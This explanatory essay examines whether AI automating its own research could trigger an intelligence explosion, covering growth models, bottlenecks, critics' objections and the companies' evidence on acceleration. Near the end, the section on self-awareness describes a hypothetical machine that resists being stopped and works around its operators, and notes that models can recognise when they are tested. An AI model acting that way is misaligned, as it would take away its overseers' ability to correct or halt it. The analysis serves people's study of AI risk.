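The letter r can be confusing because papers define it differently. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) uses it for the whole exponent, 1+λ−β. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) uses it for the ratio λ/β, as does most empirical work, which calls this ratio "returns to research effort". In the top row of the table, Ord's r is 1.2 and the ratio is 1.5. Both are above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, so either can be used to tell whether growth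 accelerates. But putting one paper's r into another paper's formula will give the wrong speed if the two define r differently.

The equation also treats better AI as equivalent to more AI. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that this implies enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. That implication seems wrong, but rejecting it does not clearly make an explosion less likely. If talent matters more than numbers, millions of mediocre AI researchers would contribute less than the equation implies, but a gain in talent would contribute more.

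### How long each round takes

When λ exceeds β, the equation gives a date on which efficiency becomes infinite. In the top row of the table, this would happen about eleven weeks after the pace had risen tenfold. Hardly anyone working on the subject expects this, usually because they think the software would reach some limit first. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, found a more basic problem. The equation treats improvement as continuous, but real improvement comes in rounds. A company designs a model, trains it, tests it and puts it to work on the next one. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. A finite number of finite improvements cannot add up to infinity, so efficiency could become infinite by a fixed date only if the generation time shrank towards zero fast enough for infinitely many rounds to fit in before then.

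Ord illustrates this with an example that Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, published in 1985. Computers had been doubling in speed at regular intervals, say every two years. If AI did the work behind each doubling, computers that ran twice as fast would produce the next doubling in half the time. The doublings would take 2 years, 1 year, 0.5 years, 0.25 years and so on. This infinite series adds up to 4 years, so computers would be infinitely fast by year 4. In the standard model, this is the case where λ is 1 (researchers never duplicate work) and β is 0 (ideas never get harder to find).

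Now suppose that no doubling can take less than three months, because people or machines still have to make and test something. The first four doublings happen as before. The fifth also takes three months, so in year 4 computers are 32 times as fast as at the start. From then on their speed rises 16-fold a year, or about a million-fold every five years. That is still extraordinary growth, but each doubling now takes as long as the last.

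A minimum generation time does not always have this effect, because each round could bring more than the last. If efficiency doubled in one three-month round, quadrupled in the next and rose 16-fold in the one after, growth would keep accelerating without reaching infinity. Ord finds it more plausible that once rounds stop getting shorter, each one improves efficiency by roughly the same proportion. AI progress would then accelerate while machines took over the work, settle at a much faster steady rate, and level off as it approached some limit. The middle stage could be dangerous by itself. If research settled at ten times its old speed, each year would bring a decade's progress, and Ord notes that this would be enough for many of the feared consequences.

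*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) reaches a similar limit with an idea from epidemiology. Its reproduction number compares a small gain in AI's research ability with the further gain it produces in the next generation, after allowing for new ideas becoming harder to find. If the number is above 1, gains grow with each generation, as infections do in an epidemic. More money and staff can speed this up, but a gain can never multiply by more than the reproduction number in each development cycle. With a number of 1.5 and a three-month cycle, a small lead would grow at most about fivefold in a year.

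Burtsev's model also shows why a calculation for a single company could miss a runaway. Suppose that each unit of improvement at either of two laboratories leads to a further 0.7 units there and 0.4 units at the other, through published papers, shared tools and staff who change jobs. Neither would run away alone, since 0.7 is below 1, but together their reproduction number is 1.1.

### What the estimates of r show

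When efficiency and research effort both grow at steady rates, the added effort must exactly offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. λ/β then equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Researchers usually estimate r this way. Tadepalli, for example, assumes efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold. The growth rates are the logarithms of these factors, 0.92 and 0.86, and their ratio is 1.07.

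*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) gives the best-known estimates, with central figures between 1.2 and 1.9 for three branches of AI research. Other estimates, for computer vision and chess programs, include those in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden) and a 2024 survey of methods by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho.

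| Source | Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Forethought | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Tadepalli | Cost of running language models, mainly | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only one range is entirely above 1. The range for reinforcement learning, the third branch that Ho and Whitfill examined, runs from 0.38 to 2.71, which covers everything from a rapid slowdown to explosive acceleration.

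Chan and colleagues, a group that includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, used the Ho and Whitfill figures to calculate how fast progress might accelerate. The averages for the three branches are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. If efficiency starts out doubling every 4.5 months, each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before, and after about 17 months the pace has risen more than tenfold. The calculation assumes that AI has fully automated the research, that r stays constant, and that nothing else slows progress.

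A λ of 1.40 is odd because it implies that doubling the staff would more than double the output, which can't happen if λ measures duplicated effort. The data seem to give a more precise estimate of the ratio of the two exponents than of the exponents themselves, but speed depends on the difference between them. Lowering λ to 1 while keeping the same ratio makes β 0.72, and the same method then gives 23 months instead of 17, a modest delay compared with the other uncertainties.

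The data are a bigger worry. Ho and Whitfill measure research effort by counting the people who publish papers in a field, which misses unpublished work inside companies and help from neighbouring fields. Compute also grew quickly over the period, so some of the progress attributed to researchers probably came from more chips. If the number of chips stopped growing, r would be lower. But most estimates leave out gains from post-training and from the software around the model, which would raise r. Nobody has tested the equation at such speeds, since economists developed it for growth of a few percent a year. Ho and Whitfill call the data and assumptions behind the whole debate "shakier than most people realize". It would be hard to justify treating 1.2 to 1.9 as more than weak evidence that r is above 1.

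Cunningham and colleagues ask how much each improvement in AI helps researchers build the next one, without assuming full automation. They measure improvement in points on Epoch AI's general index. On their figures, progress would sustain its own acceleration if each point raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Anthropic's staff estimated in early 2026 that AI had made them about four times as productive, after a rise of roughly 16 points. Even this generous estimate works out to only about 9% a point, compounded. But the 9% is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the latest models add more per point than earlier ones did.

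### What could hold the loop back

A researcher with a promising idea for training a model has to test it, and that takes chips. If AI multiplied the number of researchers by a thousand while the number of chips stayed the same, most of the new researchers might have to wait to run their experiments. How much this matters depends on whether careful thinking can replace large experiments, for example by finding smaller ones that give the same information.

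In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure this using the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As compute became much cheaper relative to wages, they looked at how much more of it companies used per employee, which gives an elasticity of substitution between compute and labour. If the elasticity is above 1, extra labour can make up for a shortage of compute, and an explosion with a fixed stock of chips is possible if r is high enough. If it is below 1, the shortage eventually caps research effort, however many AI researchers there are.

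Their first model gave 2.58, well above the line. In their second model, researchers need experiments close to the size of the leading AI models, and the same data gave −0.10, which is not statistically different from zero. At zero, extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments. The two results differ because leading AI models grew faster than compute became cheaper, so an experiment at the leading scale cost more each year.

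Neither answer deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations and had to assume that every company in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10%. If the true proportion changed over the decade, both results could be badly wrong. The first is also sensitive to how compute is priced, since one check in the appendix prices it differently and lowers the result from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold. An experiment could give a better estimate. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute or, more cheaply, ask managers how much faster they would go with twice as much of either.

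Even if bottlenecks limit how fast AI software can improve, that limit could be high. Tom Davidson's post *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers a case in which labour and compute are mild complements, and finds that an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress about 30 times. At that speed, a year's progress would take about 12 days. Bottlenecks would eventually end the acceleration, but only after what is ordinarily called an intelligence explosion. In a reply to a commenter, Davidson accepts that history counts against a lower limit in this simple model, because the ratio of labour to compute has varied enormously without either one halting progress. He adds that this argument is weaker if the scarce input is large experiments, so the disagreement again depends on the choice between Whitfill and Wu's two models.

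Compute could also limit the use of new algorithms after they are discovered. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that some algorithmic improvements help mainly in very large training runs. With a fixed number of chips, AI researchers might keep finding better algorithms that nobody could fully use.

Data is another possible limit. Chan and colleagues report that after 2028 the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress. Developers have partly got around this with reinforcement learning, which works best where a computer can check the answer. A computer can often do this in AI research, by changing a training procedure and measuring the result, but less often in biology. So the abilities that improve AI might advance quickly while abilities in medicine or diplomacy lagged behind. Cunningham and colleagues think such a narrow acceleration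 is more likely in the near term than a broad one. The large gap in late 2026 between models' abilities in mathematics and in office work makes this plausible.

Some research tasks may also be hard to automate. If AI does 90% of the work and every task is indispensable, all the human staff can move to the remaining 10%, and research goes at most ten times as fast, however many AIs do the rest. If strong work on one task can partly make up for weak work on another, the limit is much higher. With the degree of substitution that Tadepalli uses as a baseline, research could go at most about 370 times as fast.

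Tadepalli includes this problem in the calculation and finds that a runaway requires AI both to become cheaper to run and to take over the remaining human tasks, each quickly enough. If AI only became cheaper, research would still have to wait for people to do their tasks, while automating more tasks without making AI cheaper would spread the same chips over more work. To estimate the speed of automation, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons and assumes that research has the same mix of long and short tasks as METR's test. Each doubling of the horizon then lets AI take over about 60% of the work that people still do, so a human share of 50% would fall to 20% and then to 8%.

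On these figures, automation scores 3.45, well above the 1 that the condition requires, while efficiency barely passes at 1.07. When Tadepalli drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, both conditions held in 49% of the draws. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, and the model leaves out the compute needed for experiments. His result for automation also looks too favourable, because he treats length as the only thing that makes a task hard. Models that finish week-long programming tasks still design experiments that METR's researchers can't use, and a longer time horizon may do little to change that. The finding about efficiency is more useful, because knowing exactly how fast AI is becoming cheaper to run would remove 45% of the uncertainty in the model, nearly twice as much as knowing all the other inputs together.

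Finally, training takes time. Chan and colleagues put the longest runs at three months or more. In the two-year example, efficiency is doubling every 11 days by the time the pace has risen tenfold, so it would double about eight times during one such run. Companies could hardly keep up that pace if every improvement had to wait for a new model. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* answers that better algorithms have made training runs and experiments more efficient, so runs could keep getting shorter. This is partly right, but a company has to choose between using each gain to shorten training and using it to improve the model. After an eightfold gain, it could train an equally good model in about 11 days or a much better one in three months, and a runaway needs models that are both better and quicker to train. Developers can also improve an existing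 model through post-training, or make it cheaper to run, without starting again, though nobody knows how far that can go. Ord expects each of these processes to reach some minimum length, and suggests requiring companies to report their generation times.

Acceleration also needs room for improvement. Davidson and Houlden guess that, after AI has automated the research, software could become between a million and ten million billion times more efficient before reaching effective limits. The two-year example requires a 100,000-fold gain and Chan and colleagues' example requires about a 360-fold gain, both below the lower estimate.

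### Chollet's and Thorstad's objections

François Chollet, whose puzzles measure how well a system learns new skills, argued against runaway self-improvement in a 2017 essay, *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. He wrote that intelligence is always specialised for some body and environment, so there is no single quantity called "intelligence" that a machine could keep increasing. He also argued that a brain does not become powerful by itself, since very clever people mostly lead ordinary lives and none has designed a mind better than their own. In his view, inventions come from the accumulated work of millions of people across a civilisation, and any better AI would have to come from the same source.

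Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, replied the same year that people have walked on the moon with brains that didn't evolve for it, so some abilities carry over very widely. A runaway also wouldn't require AI to be good in every environment, only at AI research. The point about civilisation is a sound objection to Good's single ultraintelligent machine, but a weaker one to present systems, which learn from a large part of what civilisation has written and run in many copies. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI reached expert level at today's running costs, OpenAI's computers alone could do the work of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, which is much more like a scientific community than a lone genius.

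Chollet's best argument is that science is already a self-improving system. It produces better instruments, computers and methods, which scientists use to do more science. The number of scientists and the money they spend have grown exponentially, yet he judges that progress has been roughly linear, because each field uses up its easier problems and larger communities find it harder to coordinate. β and λ describe these same effects. But science has never been able to manufacture scientists, whereas more efficient AI software increases the number of AI systems that can do research. Past science is therefore good evidence of how hard new ideas are to find, but weak evidence of what happens when research also produces the researchers.

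The philosopher David Thorstad made a more systematic case in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). One of his main arguments is that good ideas become harder to find. For example, doubling the density of a computer chip now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. He adds that any process that speeds up tends to meet a bottleneck, and that chips and energy face physical limits. He also argues that performance often rises only linearly while computing power rises exponentially, with chess programs as a standard example. He concludes that a claim as striking as the singularity hypothesis needs much stronger evidence than its supporters have given.

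The chip example actually supports the case for a runaway. Research effort grew 18-fold in a little over 40 years, while chip density doubled roughly every two years. As logarithmic growth rates, these are about 7% and 35% a year. Dividing the growth rate of density by that of effort gives an r of about 5. The figure for effort includes spending on equipment, so r for labour alone would be lower, but it would have to be about a fifth of that to fall to 1. Ideas about chips did become much harder to find, but progress per unit of effort would still have been enough for a runaway if faster chips had been able to do all the research.

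Chess is also a poor example, because whether progress looks linear or exponential depends on the scale. Players' ratings use the Elo scale, which Ord points out is logarithmic. Every 400 points multiply the odds of beating a given opponent by ten, so a steady rise in Elo is an exponential rise in the odds. Neither scale is obviously the right one for intelligence, and neither measures how much a better system speeds up the next round of research, which is what matters for a runaway.

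Thorstad is more convincing about bottlenecks and the burden of proof. He attacks the hypothesis that growth will keep accelerating until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Showing that r is above 1 today would not establish this, because r could fall below 1 long before then, and Chan and colleagues agree that it must eventually. But his argument is much weaker against a shorter burst of growth. Chan and colleagues calculate that reaching a tenfold pace takes between eight and nine doublings of efficiency, and r would have to stay high for only about a year and a half.

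## How to read the evidence from companies that use AI to build AI

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish figures on how much of their own research AI now does. Most measure activity, such as lines of code, hours of agent time and experiments started. A company can increase all of these without its models improving any faster. AI is speeding up its own development only if better models lead to more research progress, and that progress brings the next better model sooner.

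### Code written

Code is the easiest output to count, but it is the weakest evidence that AI is speeding up research. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports that as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released its coding agent, Claude Code. But the share could reach 100% without making research any faster if AI wrote code only at the pace engineers used to.

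Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company calls this figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Some of the code also does jobs that nobody would have bothered with before. In an earlier study of its staff, Anthropic found that 27% of the work they did with Claude was of this kind, including dashboards that were nice to have.

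Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). At the upper end, programmers did 2.8 times as much coding for 1.3 times as many releases, so releases grew roughly as the fourth root of coding. If AI research responded in the same way, eight times as much code would make it about 1.7 times as productive.

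METR (2026) estimated a larger gain in a note on Anthropic's eightfold figure. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, a standard economic model implies that eight times the code makes them √8, or 2.8, times as productive. Every model METR tried gave more than 2. These estimates assume that a line of code is as useful as it was before 2025. If AI models write twice as many lines for the same job, the real increase is fourfold and researchers are only twice as productive. The square root may suit AI research better than the fourth root, since a company doesn't have to find customers for an experiment, but nobody has measured this.

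### Tasks finished

Anthropic also surveyed 130 of its researchers in March 2026. The median respondent estimated that they produced around four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Anthropic expects that the true gain was somewhat lower.

There is good reason to doubt people's estimates of how much AI speeds up their work. In a randomised trial in early 2025, Becker and colleagues found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, though the developers believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, but people have probably not become much better at judging their own speed. Technical workers surveyed by METR (2026) estimated that AI made their work twice as valuable in March 2026, up from 1.3 times as valuable a year earlier. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any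 group, perhaps because they remembered the trial. METR (2026) had also criticised an earlier staff survey by Anthropic for its sample size and how it framed its questions.

Agent time is easier to measure than productivity. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total had been smaller than the humans'. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, put the ratio there at 6 to 1 in August. The two companies count different staff and different kinds of agent use, so the higher ratio doesn't show that Anthropic is further ahead. Agent time also measures input, not output, so an agent that makes no progress in eight hours still adds a full workday to the total.

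OpenAI therefore also measured how often agents succeeded at the tasks its researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. An intervention might be a one-line correction or an afternoon of repairs, but either way a person had to monitor the work. OpenAI says that it has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The frequent interventions are compatible with that claim, because the goal assumes human direction.

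People's attention is already scarce. Wilmers and colleagues found that even Anthropic's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Employees have started building tools to monitor the agents instead. How much the agents can do without close supervision therefore matters a lot. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that the share of work done with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

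This is one of the most striking company figures, but it is hard to extrapolate. A straight line through the two points reaches 90% in September 2027. An S-curve, which new technologies often follow as they spread, would get there around the turn of this year. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, whose extrapolation of Anthropic's data has Claude leading the company's research by mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year. A rising share could mean that the agents need less supervision, or that busy staff are giving them less than they need.

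### Experiments run

At OpenAI, the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026. This number is a closer measure of research progress than the amount of code written, since new ideas about training have to be tested. But OpenAI's compute had also grown significantly since 2025, so its researchers could probably have run more experiments even without AI. The company adds that compute may become a tighter limit as other bottlenecks disappear.

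Anthropic runs a more controlled test. It gives each model it releases some code that trains a small AI system, and asks the model to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. The comparison is fair because the models and people all start from the same code, and it shows that the models became far better at this kind of work within a year.

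This result does not show that Anthropic can train Claude 52 times faster. The company warns that the size of the speedup depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. Even a real 52-fold speedup in one part of the process may speed up the whole far less. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system with two necessary parts, of which AI improves only one. If both parts take the same time at first, making one 52 times faster cuts the total time by just under half. Speeding up that part further then saves almost no time. They expect this to produce "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then slows because most of the remaining time goes to the part AI hasn't improved.

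AI appears to have contributed less to a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, probably because people had already found most of the easy speedups. METR (2026) found that four of the contest's records between late 2025 and early 2026 were credited jointly to an AI agent and a person. Teams had built all four agents specifically for this sort of research. In April, METR described the agents' contributions as relatively shallow, but several generations of better models have come out since then.

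Optimising code has a fixed goal, but in another test Anthropic gave a group of agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was 0% if the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% if it did as well as it would after training on correct answers. Two human researchers scored about 23% in a week. The agents scored 97%, and they proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment themselves.

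However, the agents worked for 800 hours in total, while two people working for a week put in about 80. The agents' compute cost $18,000, or about $22 an hour, so a company could easily afford the extra hours, but the result doesn't show that an agent is a better researcher hour for hour. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The most serious limitation is that the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. A self-improvement loop requires discoveries that make the next real model better, and this one was largely confined to the test.

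### Research directions chosen

If people still have to decide what is worth trying, they can become the slowest part of the process. Anthropic tested how well its models make such decisions, using real research sessions from early 2026. It found 129 moments when a researcher had set off in an unhelpful direction, showed the models only the work up to that point, and asked them what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It rated the model's suggestion better 51% of the time for Anthropic's best model as of November 2025, and 64% for its best as of April 2026.

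Cunningham and colleagues cite this as Mythos Preview beating humans 64% of the time, but they leave out the most important qualification, that Anthropic chose these moments because the researcher had gone wrong. When Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If both rates held in ordinary research, the researcher would have to be going wrong at more than two-thirds of such moments for a model to give better advice more than half the time. The rise from 51% to 64% is still good evidence of improvement, because the models were tested on the same moments.

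OpenAI sorted the text its coding agents produced by type of research work and found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction. This is weaker evidence that agents do little planning than it may seem, because a decision to abandon a project takes one sentence, while the project's code may take a hundred thousand lines. Planning would be a small fraction of the text even if agents did all of it. But OpenAI also states that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, and METR's difficulty in getting usable test designs from models also suggests that agents do little of this work.

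Anthropic argues that good judgement may matter less than people think. Major ideas, such as the Transformer design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. Most progress in between comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. This is a reasonable description of much AI research. But Anthropic also says that employees working with its models now come up with far more ideas and projects than the company can pursue. That makes choosing well more valuable, and a model that only produces more ideas doesn't help much with the choice.

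### Progress gained from better AI

The most direct way to tell whether AI is speeding up its own development is to check whether new models are improving faster. METR (2026) points out two difficulties with this. The acceleration becomes visible only after it has produced a better model, and someone then has to work out how much of it came from AI and how much from people and compute.

METR worked inside Anthropic between August and October 2026 to estimate how much faster the company's models were improving. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff and included about fifteen interviews. Using Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, METR estimated that scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other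 ways of analysing the scores gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Earlier scores may have understated what Anthropic's models could do, which would make the later rise look too steep. The unreleased models also matter. Mowshowitz notes that the public ones alone could be read as a single jump followed by progress at the old rate.

METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the present acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. The models mostly speed up human researchers and cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on their own, although researchers described "signs of life", according to Globaia's page on the report.

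If METR is right about compute, software progress must have sped up by more than the headline figure. Suppose half the earlier progress came from growing compute and half from better software. If compute kept growing at its old rate, software progress would have to be three times as fast for overall progress to be twice as fast. For overall progress to be 1.4 times as fast, which is the lower estimate, software progress would have to be only 1.8 times as fast.

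Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. METR took no payment for the work, and its conclusions deserve more weight than a company's own account. But a doubling in the pace of progress doesn't prove that AI is speeding up its own development, because one good idea can raise the pace without making the next one easier to find. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, when agents could do very little research. That acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of models that reason at length before answering.

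People also disagree about how much faster researchers must work before overall progress doubles. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* quotes Anthropic's estimate that it would take roughly ten times the gain the company had observed, or about fortyfold. The post's own guess is about fivefold. METR's later finding supports the lower number, since it would be very surprising if Anthropic's researchers had become 40 times as fast by October.

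### The threshold for acceleration that sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues set a condition of a 15% gain in research productivity for each point on Epoch's index. They calculate the 15% by tracing how an improvement in AI speeds up research and how that research then improves AI. A single increase in speed is not enough to meet the condition, because progress would have to keep getting faster with no growth in human staff, compute or other outside inputs.

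Past models suggest that a 1% gain in software efficiency raises a model's score on Epoch's index by about 0.065 points. For the loop to sustain itself, that higher score has to raise research effort enough to produce another 1% gain in efficiency. Efficiency and research effort have both been growing about threefold a year, which gives a return to research effort (r) of 1, so another 1% of efficiency takes 1% more effort. Each point on the index would therefore have to raise research effort by about 15% (1% divided by 0.065). Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

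The staff's fourfold estimate, which works out to 9% a point, falls short of this. Both the estimate and r are uncertain, and they can be varied together over the same 16-point rise:

| Gain in productivity over 16 points | Gain per point | r needed for self-sustaining acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 4% | 3.6 |
| 4-fold | 9% | 1.8 |
| 10-fold | 15% | 1.1 |

The middle row is uncomfortably close to some of the evidence. If r is 1.89, Ho and Whitfill's central estimate for language models, a true fourfold gain would be just past the threshold. However, growth in compute probably inflated that estimate.

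A more important correction goes the other way. Researchers' labour is only one input to research, alongside chips. If it accounts for a third of the cost, making researchers four times as productive multiplies total research effort by about 1.6 (the cube root of 4), which is only 3% a point. Another reason for caution is that OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If companies are putting in much more effort than the calculation assumes, they are getting less progress per unit of effort, and r is lower.

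The published figures suggest that self-sustaining acceleration had not begun by the middle of 2026, and Cunningham and colleagues reach the same conclusion. They are less sure how long this will last, because moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the latest points are worth twice the average, the condition for self-sustaining acceleration may already hold without anyone having measured it.

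Anthropic's safety policy has a lower threshold, "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The company reaches it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that Anthropic told investors it "may imminently meet" this condition, and argues that METR's findings show it already has. She seems to be right if METR's central estimate is right, but a company could double its pace once and then stay at that speed. Readers can learn more by watching whether the pace doubles again, and whether this takes fewer points of improvement than the last doubling did.

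Companies could make this evidence much easier to judge by publishing more figures. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to report how quickly their software is becoming more efficient, how they divide research spending among people, experiments and AI agents, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Companies could do this without revealing the advances themselves.

### What AI researchers expect

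For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (March 2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other firms and nonprofits. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Most described the same path, in which AI first helps with code, then handles parts of research under human direction, and finally runs the whole process. They disagreed about how soon this would happen and what would follow, and the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers.

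The 20 out of 25 figure doesn't show what the profession as a whole thinks. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, of whom only about one in seven took part. They found many of the invitees through papers on self-improving AI, workshops on related subjects, or recommendations from earlier participants. People who think automated research is a fantasy are less likely to write papers about it or accept an interview. The split between academics and company staff is also hard to interpret, because the staff see unreleased models but work for firms that profit from high expectations.

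Their expectations about secrecy matter more for reading the evidence. Of the 20 who gave a clear view, half thought that companies would reserve models capable of AI research for internal use, and only a fifth expected public release. If the half who expected internal use are right, tests of public models will increasingly fail to show the acceleration.

The interviews took place in August and September 2025, and events have since moved faster than many forecasters expected. In a METR study from that August, experts gave a median 20% chance, and superforecasters 8%, that the growth rate of effective compute (compute multiplied by software efficiency) would triple by 2029. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, who follows the subject closely, had expected AI research to speed up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance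 that an AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028.

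## How to decide whether self-awareness matters

The calculation of a runaway does not depend on whether the machines doing the research are self-aware. In the popular version of the claim, though, self-awareness makes a useful machine dangerous. The word can mean several things. Some kinds of self-awareness would make a machine harder to control, but the kind depicted in films probably would not.

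### Four things the word can mean

Phenomenal consciousness means having subjective experiences. Someone who touches a hot stove pulls their hand away and also feels pain. A robot with a heat sensor could pull its hand away just as fast, but nobody knows how to tell from the movement whether it felt anything.

Even simple machines can have a self-model. A robot vacuum cleaner, for example, tracks its position and battery level so that it can return to its dock before the battery runs out. Language models have partial self-models too. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) cites research from 2022 in which larger models were better at predicting which questions they would get right.

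Situational awareness is a model's usable knowledge of what it is and what situation it is in. A model has some if it can correctly identify the company that made it or recognise that it is being tested. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that researchers study this ability purely through behaviour, and that they cannot infer from it whether the model has experiences.

Introspection requires accurate reports on one's own inner states, but accuracy isn't enough, since a model that describes itself as a language model may only be repeating its training data. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) also requires that a different inner state would have led to a different report, and that the model did not work out the answer by reading its own earlier words. The model must also recognize that it is in that state. If researchers stimulate a network until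 it produces the word "love", that does not mean it has noticed a thought about love.

A machine can do great damage with almost no self-awareness. *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), published by MIRI, an institute that studies AI risk, gives the example of Knight Capital. In 2012, the company's faulty trading software made millions of trades in 45 minutes and lost it $440 million. The software contained nothing that represented the company, its owners or the mistake.

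But the old prediction is about a machine that resists people's attempts to stop it, which Knight Capital's software did not do. Such a machine would need a good deal of situational awareness. To get around its operators reliably, it would have to represent, in some form, that it had operators and what they could do. It would also need enough of a self-model to work out how an action would affect its ability to continue. Introspection would help it less, and it would not obviously need to feel anything.

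### Why a machine could be dangerous without experience

How much harm a system does depends on what it can do and what it is directed towards, and we can describe both without mentioning experience. A chess program defends its king because it searches through possible moves and rejects the ones that lose. Learning that the program feels nothing would not help its opponent find a better move. A homing missile compares the direction of its target with its own heading, then steers to align the two. A pilot trying to escape needs to know how fast the missile flies and how tightly it turns, not whether it is conscious.

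The same is true of more general systems. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates cognitive capability (what a system can do on specified tasks) from agency (how it selects and carries out actions once people put it to use). Neither requires consciousness. A mediocre model that runs a power grid may be more dangerous than a highly capable one that only answers questions.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook, made the point with a thought experiment in *Human Compatible* (2019), which Rufin VanRullen's *AI Consciousness and Existential Risk* (2025) quotes. Suppose you analyse a program and find that running it will destroy the human race, then learn that running it will also create a form of machine consciousness. Russell wrote that your prediction should stay the same: "It makes absolutely no difference." The philosopher Nick Bostrom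 had taken the same position in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he called his definition of superintelligence "noncommittal regarding qualia", the felt qualities of experience.

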